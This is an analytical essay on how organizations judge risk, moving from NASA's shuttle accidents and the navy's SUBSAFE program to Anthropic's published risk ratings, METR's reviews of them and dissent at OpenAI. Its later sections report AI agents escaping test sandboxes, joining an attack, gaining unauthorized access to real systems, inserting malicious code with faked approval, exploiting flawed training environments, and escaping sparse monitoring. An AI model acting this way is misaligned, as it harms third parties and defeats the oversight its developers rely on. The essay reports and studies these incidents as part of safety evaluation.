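In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and hot gas reached the second, backup O-ring. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the seals. But the erosion of the first ring was within past experience, the second ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return, so the work got little priority. In the month before Challenger's launch, NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its reporting system.

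On the evening before the launch, with even colder weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay. During a two-and-a-half-hour conference call among 34 people, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers now had to prove that the flight was unsafe, whereas normally they had to show that it was safe. They lacked the data because nobody had treated the cold as urgent. Thiokol's managers talked privately off the line, voted without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation. Nobody spoke when a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add.

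Each step in such a process can look cautious. Suppose a team accepts damage up to 25% worse than the worst it has survived. After five such steps, it will accept about three times the original damage (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05) without ever approving a large single increase.

Groupthink doesn't explain most of this history. The O-ring decisions took years and involved many offices, and most people were following the rules, so a flaw could become routine without anyone suppressing a doubt. The silence at the end of the call looks more like groupthink, but Thiokol's engineers later testified that managers' authority had intimidated them and that they didn't have the data to object further. A devil's advocate on the call would have lacked the same data. It would have helped more if, years earlier, someone had compared each anomaly with the original specification instead of with the previous flight.

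Belief in the mission may make it easier to normalize a flaw in this way, though staff who worked only for pay could do it too. The Challenger inquiry blamed NASA's "can-do" attitude, a legacy of the Apollo moon program, and the Columbia board added that it can make people reluctant to say something cannot be done.

Feynman saw no sign among the shuttle's software developers of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere at NASA. An independent team took an adversarial attitude to their work and tested each program as a customer would. Everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, and Feynman reports only about six of them. The developers worked on the same shuttle program as the groups he criticized, so the contrast favors the view that checks matter more than hiring. But software is also easier to test to failure than a rocket. The result was still not perfect, and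 Orr (2015) cites NASA's later estimate that a software error had a 1 in 600 chance of killing the first crew.

### What had returned by the time of Columbia

In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The damage let hot gas in as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven crew members died. Investigators found that foam had come off the same area of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which they had images. Months before the launch, NASA's headquarters safety office had put the chance of foam coming off there at 1%. The office had counted only the flights since the last foam loss it knew of, so it left out several earlier foam losses.

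The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. Schedule pressure had returned, this time from a deadline for the space station. NASA was again treating an experimental vehicle as routine, and its safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to supervise. Engineers who wanted images of the damaged wing had to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for them, although only the images could have shown whether the danger was real.

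In one respect, things were worse before Columbia than before Challenger. Booster engineers had documented their growing concern before Challenger, but the board found no similar documents about foam. NASA had come to regard foam damage as a maintenance problem.

This case weakens the argument for relying on rules over hiring, because NASA had plenty of rules. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the many procedures, panels and post-Challenger reforms had encouraged a false sense of safety. Launch reviews required signatures from everyone responsible, which in practice left nobody accountable. The risk models were also too optimistic. A 1998 analysis estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 234. According to Benjamin and colleagues, a change in how NASA applied the foam then unexpectedly raised the real risk by about 80%.

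### How the navy chose people and checked their work

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the navy's nuclear propulsion program from its beginnings in the late 1940s until 1982, and personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join it. Future president Jimmy Carter recalled that Rickover asked whether he had done his best at the Naval Academy. When Carter admitted he had not always, Rickover asked why not. The question tested candor and personal standards, not enthusiasm for submarines, so Rickover's hiring was mission-driven only in a loose sense.

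The program, known as Naval Reactors, also encourages "bad news" and minority opinions, according to the Columbia board, which studied it as a model for NASA. If nobody offers a minority opinion, managers have to examine the decision critically themselves. Since 1996 the program has taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA, the board reports, had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers.

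The navy's demanding officer selection program did not prevent the loss of the nuclear submarine Thresher, which sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 such joints. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers tested 145 of them, on the condition that the tests not delay the ship, and found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been substandard. The navy had this evidence but no rule that required anyone to act on it.

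It created one within two months. The SUBSAFE program covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface in an emergency. It divides authority among three independent offices:

- The program manager handles cost and schedule.
- The technical authority sets the safety requirements and alone can approve exceptions.
- The safety and quality office audits the work.

In the US nuclear navy, a manager who is behind schedule can't save time by waiving a requirement. The navy also won't certify a submarine without written evidence of each step, no matter how good the work is or how trusted the workers are. But it also gives people a personal stake in the submarine's safety, since many designers and senior managers go to sea on its trials.

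The navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the next 40 years, but it lost only one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has sunk, according to Naval Sea Systems Command.

The drop is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE may not explain all of it. Submarines of the 1910s and 1920s were much cruder, so losses would probably have fallen anyway. Cox (2018) also warns in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that the number of losses depends on how one counts them, since the navy raised some sunken boats and returned them to service.

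The navy's reactor record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By 2003 the navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. Benjamin and colleagues count three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years at commercial plants, or one per 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the navy would still have had about a one in three chance of having no meltdowns.

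Neither record shows that navy staff are well calibrated. The board notes that the submarine program's safety assessments are deterministic, meaning they check whether a design meets fixed requirements and don't estimate how likely it is to fail. There are therefore no probabilities to score. The navy may have operated safely because it didn't rely on anyone's estimate of a small risk.

### Preoccupation with failure, and Sagan's reply

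High-reliability theory grew out of studies of organizations that run hazardous operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It holds that good design and management can compensate for human error. One of its central ideas is preoccupation with failure, which means treating every small error as a possible symptom of a larger problem and being suspicious of a long run of success. NASA did the opposite when it counted eroded O-rings as evidence of a safety margin.

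Dedicated people don't automatically have this attitude. In the mid-1980s the navy set up an independent safety office, whose auditors found lapses in SUBSAFE work. Senior experts then carried out a review and found what Sullivan calls "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to see standards as goals. The navy's staff had started to drift much as NASA's had, but auditors with no schedule to meet caught it before another submarine sank.

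*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on disasters such as Challenger to argue that organizations that build AI should accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers. An employer could look for this trait whether or not a candidate believes in its mission, but an interview that rewards enthusiasm would probably miss it. The paper is concerned with harm from AI systems in use, and it rejects the focus on hypothetical future AI that motivates many mission-driven employees of AI companies.

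The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder and shot at it. A wrongly wired alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin then sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan found many more such close calls than people had expected from the military's safety record.

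He argued that the strong discipline and loyalty high-reliability theorists admire can also hide danger. Members who love their organization may protect its reputation by covering up mistakes or explaining them away, and may dismiss outside criticism. The organization then learns little from its near misses, and researchers who rely on its records overestimate its safety.

Sagan's objection applies less to the navy's record of lost submarines than to its records of smaller failures. Loyal sailors can't conceal the loss of a submarine, so the fall in sinkings is real. They could conceal a skipped inspection or a stuck valve, and outside audits helped reveal the complacency of the 1980s. If a company has hired for loyalty as well as belief in its mission, its count of near misses is less reliable than its count of disasters.

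### What two chosen cases can prove

NASA is famous in this field for its failures and the nuclear navy for its successes, so comparing them exaggerates any differences between them. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle that flew a few times a year on a tight budget. The navy built many similar submarines, and its SUBSAFE program was relatively immune to budget pressure. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in their safety records.

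The comparison shows that organizations with devoted staff can have very bad or very good outcomes. It doesn't show that devotion makes no difference, because there was no otherwise identical organization with indifferent employees to compare with either one. Dedication may have helped navy personnel follow tedious rules and made NASA employees reluctant to stop a launch.

The evidence within NASA is stronger because engineers, managers and software testers shared an employer and a purpose but judged risk very differently. Differences in their jobs, information and pressures are a more likely explanation than their belief in spaceflight. The Air Force's launch record hints at the same thing. The Aerospace Corporation, which faces no schedule or cost pressure, is paid by the Air Force to verify that its rockets are ready. The board reports that 2.9% of these launches failed, compared with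 14.6% in the commercial sector, though the rockets and payloads presumably differed too.

Rocket launches fail often enough for engineers to learn from the failures. Benjamin and colleagues found that for several launch vehicles, the chance of failure halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each cause after it appeared. SUBSAFE inspectors get even faster feedback, because they can test thousands of parts without risking a crew. Nobody can learn about global catastrophes through repeated trials like these.

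The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger gave NASA almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate of the risk or the engineers', because that record was just 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. Losing one shuttle in 25 flights was nearly 800 times as likely if the engineers were right. O-ring erosion could have provided some of that evidence earlier and without any deaths, but NASA had already reclassified the erosion as normal.

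## How AI companies' published risk judgments have held up

Outsiders could compare NASA's risk estimates with the outcomes of its launches, but they have much less evidence for checking AI companies' estimates. Anthropic rates catastrophic risk with phrases such as "low" and "very low", and no AI catastrophe has happened that could prove one of these ratings wrong. Outsiders can still examine how the company reached a rating and whether it changed the rating when new evidence came in. The best-documented example is a rating based largely on the opinions of 16 employees.

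### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) called the risk of a catastrophe from AI models that automate research "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, could not yet take over its researchers' work.

Anthropic's tests were no longer much help in deciding whether Opus 4.6 could match an entry-level researcher. On one internal suite of research tasks, the model reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks. On another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that it could no longer rule out a match above 0.6. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey.

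Anthropic asked 16 technical employees whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own). Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. Employees said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities.

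At first, however, five of the 16 had chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up by direct message with only those five, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card.

Following up with only one side biases the count even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose three of the five had misread the question and switched to "unlikely" once someone explained it, and two of the other eleven had misread it and would have switched the other way. Asking everyone again would have left four employees who thought the model might meet the threshold, but asking only the five would have left two.

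### METR's verdict

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this part of the report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% had to choose the same option as one who put it at one in a thousand. If all 16 employees had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could have published the same result, even though a 40% chance is too high to rule anything out.

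METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged employees toward low answers. Employees read in the opening line that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, which would have required stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

One of the five employees never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but its report still counted the missing answer as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and had no reason to think that the follow-up messages had strongly pressured anyone, though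 it saw only summaries of them.

Even a well-designed survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI can be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If models ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. The rating seems to have been right, but Anthropic published it before some of the best evidence for it existed. A Brier score would not reflect this problem, because it does not account for the reasons behind an estimate.

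The employees' answers were also a forecast with a deadline. By May, nobody had reported turning Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher, so "unlikely" was apparently the better answer. But an answer of "under 50%" is compatible with any Brier score from 0 to 0.25, so we can't tell whether the employees were well calibrated or merely on the correct side of 50%.

METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, a right METR hopes to remove from future agreements. Anthropic did not block publication or redact anything. METR was also free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

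Two earlier reviews, both about the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, had similar results. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, after interviewing key employees and asking whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. A draft of the review listed 23 objections, and the final version listed 12 after Anthropic revised its report. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted a rating of "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

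In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found parts of the argument weak. Anthropic's staff may be better at judging these risks than at justifying their judgments, though METR's agreement doesn't prove those judgments right.

### What Anthropic changed afterward

On April 7, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, reported a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected a "clarifying dialogue" would lower these numbers, as one had last time, but did not hold one.

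The original answers suggest that staff opinion hardly changed between the two models. Five of 16 employees (31%) declined to call replacement unlikely for Opus 4.6, and at most five of 18 (28%) thought that Mythos Preview could manage it already or had an even chance. The published results appear to show a rise from nobody to as many as five people, but most of that difference came from dropping the follow-up, though the questions may also have differed. Oddly, a much better model didn't produce more positive answers. Perhaps the survey measured how people interpreted the question as much as what they thought of the model.

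METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its objections on March 25, so Anthropic could have published the unadjusted answers in response. It could also have run out of time, or carried out the survey before the list arrived. Anthropic followed little, if any, of METR's other advice. METR wanted a larger sample, and Anthropic added two people. METR also suggested adding a "<1%" option or letting participants enter any percentage, using more neutral wording, and describing how long participants had used the model. The system card mentions none of these changes.

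This time Anthropic relied less on the survey and based its conclusion mainly on a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety policy. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked. The company called this an informed decision but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". To convey the intuition behind it, the company published examples of the model's mistakes, including one in which Mythos Preview reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. Relying more on one executive's impression than on a flawed survey made the rating depend even more on internal judgment.

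Later documents came closer to following METR's advice to use other kinds of evidence. The June system card for Claude Mythos 5 lists sections on the pace of AI research inside the company and on external testing, but none on a staff survey. In August, a second risk report introduced CoBench, a test that measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8%, while the company thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Anthropic had also set a threshold of 0.6 on its earlier test, and when Opus 4.6 crossed it, the company turned to a survey. If a model reaches 85% on CoBench, outsiders will see whether Anthropic gives this threshold more weight.

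### Whether the hiring explains the flaws

Critics of mission-driven hiring could see the survey as motivated reasoning, since Anthropic scrutinized only the answers it presumably didn't want. Several of METR's other objections concern details that also made the risk look lower: the opening line, the label on the table, the miscounted answer and a missing word. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the model's scaffolding, but the published report left out "modest", which made the employees' "no" sound stronger than it was.

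All five faults leaned toward reassurance. If each had been equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean that way only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But METR was reviewing a reassuring argument and had good reason to look for faults that weakened it. The follow-up also has an innocent explanation, since people who run surveys naturally ask about surprising answers.

This could have happened without staff who believe in a mission. A company that hired people motivated only by pay would also want to release its model and could write the same survey. Anthropic's employees also disagreed with one another. Nearly a third gave the inconvenient answer under their own names, in a survey that told them its purpose. Anthropic removed that disagreement when it processed the answers, so a rule against selective follow-ups would have helped more than hiring different people.

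METR had its own reason to distrust such surveys. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 software developers who knew their projects well. The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

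Nobody had hired these developers for their beliefs about AI, so people can badly misjudge its effect on their own work even without mission-driven hiring. The developers also overestimated how useful AI was, whereas critics suspect Anthropic's staff of underestimating it. If the staff shared the developers' tendency, they would have exaggerated what Opus 4.6 could do, and the survey would have erred on the side of caution. But judging how much a tool speeds up one's work differs from judging whether it could replace a colleague, and METR cites the trial only as a reason to doubt that respondents are calibrated. Anthropic's employees may also have had trouble judging AI's effect on their work. Their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, and differences between their jobs may not fully explain that spread.

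To isolate the effect of mission-driven hiring, researchers would need to ask a question with the same wording at several companies that hire differently. No company besides Anthropic appears to have published a comparable survey.

### Ratings from February to August

Anthropic's August report covered events up to July 15, 2026. Two of its four ratings had risen since February, and it corrected one of the February ratings.

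| Catastrophic risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

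The differences between these labels are hard to interpret. February's report used both "low" and "very low" for automated research, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes that rating as staying at "low". In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first summarized the misalignment risk as "low", and the company corrected this to "very low" 16 days later. As thezvi points out, Anthropic does not strictly define the labels. He leans toward calling the misalignment risk "medium".

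Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the misalignment rating rose after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's August report maintains that the company's argument "likely still supports" the old rating, in the words of critics' summaries, and that the company raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior staff disagreed about the increase. The evidence comes from a review by a copy of Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave access to internal messages, documents and code and asked to check the draft for omissions. The review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company" and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and published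 them, but did not rewrite the section. The open disagreement counts against the idea that the company's staff all think alike about risk, although nobody outside the company knows how many people took each side.

The correction to February's rating had a different cause. Anthropic runs classifiers, or automatic filters, that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A software setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught.

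When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model search the old transcripts. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap caused any harm, but concedes that the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown failures of this kind exist.

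In its February report, the company had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Wishful thinking can't easily explain this mistake, because nobody seems to have known of any bad news to explain away. The oversight is awkward for defenders of mission-driven hiring, who expect committed staff to be good at imagining how a system could fail. A routine test that sent a forbidden request through every platform would probably have found the gap, whoever ran it.

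### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during the episode that led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, after an outside testing company mistakenly left a connection to the internet open. In a letter published by Casar's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and asked whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents.

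Days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access with their usual safeguards off. According to ai.rud.is, ten of 122 runs led to 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to fake approval for it.

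In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while ten in 122 is about one in 12. Test conditions evidently matter so much that neither figure shows how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic argues for a low rating partly because it expects that a misaligned model would misbehave repeatedly and that monitors would catch it at least once. The company monitors its most common kinds of agent traffic closely, but at the time it sampled only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models use tools. A model would have to repeat an action there about 350 times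 before a monitor had an even chance of looking at it at least once (0.998³⁴⁶ ≈ 0.5).

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to "motivated reasoning" by the models, which may have interpreted signs of the real internet as part of a simulation. That explanation fits the British test less well. The AI Security Institute reported in October that the rate of attacks did not fall when it replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person.

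The same Anthropic document describes a series of small risk judgments that staff got wrong. Automated monitors had flagged some training environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, because a model could succeed in them by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. It doesn't say how often reviewers wrongly upheld a flag, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers were biased toward reassurance or just overworked. By that spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them.

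The company also accepted some substantial delays. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Defenders of mission-driven hiring would expect this of a company committed to its mission, but a purely commercial company might do the same to protect its product from theft and failures.

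### What a revised rating can reveal

August's higher misalignment rating doesn't prove that February's was too low. February's was mainly about Opus 4.6, while August's covered Mythos 5 and a still stronger internal model. Both ratings could have been right if the later models were more dangerous.

The biological weapons correction is better evidence of an error, because Anthropic gave two different answers about the same models in the same month. A missing fact caused the difference, but a careful estimate should allow for missing facts, and the shuttle's history suggests that this allowance may need to be large.

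A bias in a company's risk estimates could become visible over many revisions, even without a catastrophe, because a calibrated forecaster shouldn't expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose a company puts a risk at 1% and sees a one in five chance of an incident that would raise its estimate to 4%. If no incident occurs, it should lower the estimate to 0.25%, so that the weighted average of the two possibilities is still 1% (0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25%). If it would leave the estimate at 1% instead, its expected future estimate is 1.6%, and it should have started there.

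Anthropic's labels are too coarse for this test, since an estimate could fall from 1% to 0.25% and still be labelled "very low". A company that wanted outsiders to check its calibration could publish numerical forecasts of less serious events, such as the chance that one of its models will break into an outside system in the next six months. Outsiders would have had several outcomes to score by October 2026.

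Companies can also keep a rating steady by changing what it measures. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to be AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It is now AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The narrower definition may be justified, but someone who saw only the "low" ratings in February and August would not know that the threshold had changed.

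A company that issues frequent corrections is not necessarily worse at judging risk than its rivals. The Next Web found no rival that had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. As with Edmondson's hospital wards, the organization that reports the most errors may be the one that looks for and admits them.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

A comparison between companies would show whether those that hire more for mission judge risk better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models.

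METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face attack that summer fits the warning well, though METR had not given a probability that could be scored.

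This is more alarming than Anthropic's judgment of "very low" risk, but the two are consistent, because a small rogue deployment that staff can quickly stop isn't a catastrophe.

METR's conclusions cover the four companies together, and it avoided inviting comparisons between them. It also let any company withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and then left. Companies could redact or anonymize their own information, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. METR says it made some of these choices because it needs good relations with the companies. Still, none of the four had the right to approve the final report, which is an improvement on METR's review of Anthropic's survey, which Anthropic could veto.

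The report mentions one difference, which is that an Anthropic employee had separately arranged for someone from METR to attack the company's internal monitoring. METR hoped to do similar work elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, the tester spent three weeks on it and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Defenders of mission-driven hiring would hope for employees who invite outsiders to find flaws, but one invitation is little evidence for a comparison.

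### Who can order an outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, can require a review. The Trust had not used that power when the August report came out, and thezvi thought it should do so for the next report at the latest.

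Anthropic has voluntarily hosted evaluators since the autumn and arranged for METR to study the summer's incidents. But a company that arranges its own reviews can influence what they cover. METR's review of February's report covered only the section on automated research, not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic later had to correct its rating. The Trust could send reviewers to the parts of a report that nobody outside the company has checked.

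## What whistleblowers and internal disputes at AI companies show

Even reviewers with good access see little of how a company's staff argue with each other about danger. The public mostly learns of these arguments when someone resigns, signs an open letter, testifies in court or talks to a reporter. Such cases can show whether people who joined for a mission notice danger and speak up, but they seldom show whether the dissenter's estimate of the danger was accurate.

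### Dissent in OpenAI's early years

One of the earliest cases became widely known only in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who joined the company in 2017, testified about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving the board. According to Local News Matters, Musk wanted to move faster toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Achiam told him that racing to build it was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". At the next staff meeting, colleagues gave Achiam a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

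The staff of OpenAI, then a young, mission-driven company, gave a colleague a trophy for challenging Musk over safety. Musk was leaving and planned to compete with them, and groups tend to welcome dissent that is also aimed at a rival. The trophy is therefore weaker evidence of how they would have treated someone who called OpenAI's own plans reckless.

Some employees who wanted a different approach left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic has since presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. The founders' complaint is easier to infer from the company they built than from any public record of what they told OpenAI's managers. Their departure took a group of worried people out of OpenAI and added a competitor to the field, so people who left partly out of concern for safety may have sped up the race.

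### The staff letter of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. At least 725 of about 770 employees, or 94%, signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned (Good Morning America, *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted*, 2023). They accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

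OpenAI's directors thought they were protecting the mission. Natasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. Piedmont Exedra reports that the board's concerns included his resistance to oversight and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. Some internal dissent had therefore reached the board, which had the power to act on it. The board removed Altman, and nearly all the staff then helped reverse that decision.

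Several things besides groupthink could explain the 94% signature rate, though critics of mission-driven hiring might see groupthink in it. Employees were about to sell shares at a price valuing the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) reported that the dispute had left that sale unfinished. Fortune's writer also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Employees may have heard mainly one side, since McCauley said the directors received reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Anyone who had not signed also became more conspicuous as the number of signatures rose.

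A signature on the letter is weak evidence of what the signer believed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who had removed Altman, but he apologized and signed after staff pressed him to change sides. He later testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Someone could sign for that reason and still think the board was right about Altman.

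Altman returned within days, and McCauley and another independent director resigned. Rosie Campbell, a safety employee who said OpenAI's mission had attracted her, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. The letter wasn't a judgment about how dangerous any AI model was, so it can't show whether the staff were well calibrated. It does show that a shared mission may not settle a dispute, because both sides can appeal to it.

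### The departures and exit agreements of 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, left the company in May 2024. The team worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed. The company then formed a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its current board members, according to VentureBeat. The committee gave safety a formal place at the top of the company without giving anyone independent of the board the power to decide.

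The same month, reporters revealed one reason the public had heard so little from former employees. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reproduces a Vox report that people leaving OpenAI had to sign restrictive exit documents quickly or risk losing equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. The agreement barred them for life from criticizing the company and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed.

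Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a statement in which he called the provision a source of real embarrassment and said he hadn't known about it. OpenAI told Vox that it was releasing former employees from the standard agreement's ban on criticism. In this case, the company clearly changed its behavior after press coverage.

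The agreements also make it harder to draw conclusions from former employees' silence before May 2024, because those who said nothing may have been content or may have been protecting their savings. Refusing to sign would have been easier for people who cared little about money, so those who did criticize OpenAI may have been unusually rich, angry or committed to their cause.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that they believed in AI's potential to bring "unprecedented benefits to humanity", but they also listed dangers including misinformation, deeper inequality and a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They did not say how likely any of these was. Their main complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising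 concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to let people raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

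### Former employees on what the mission was for

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on AI safety or policy, asked to submit a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They said that executives had repeatedly stressed the importance of nonprofit control of the company, and that this structure had helped with recruitment, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025).

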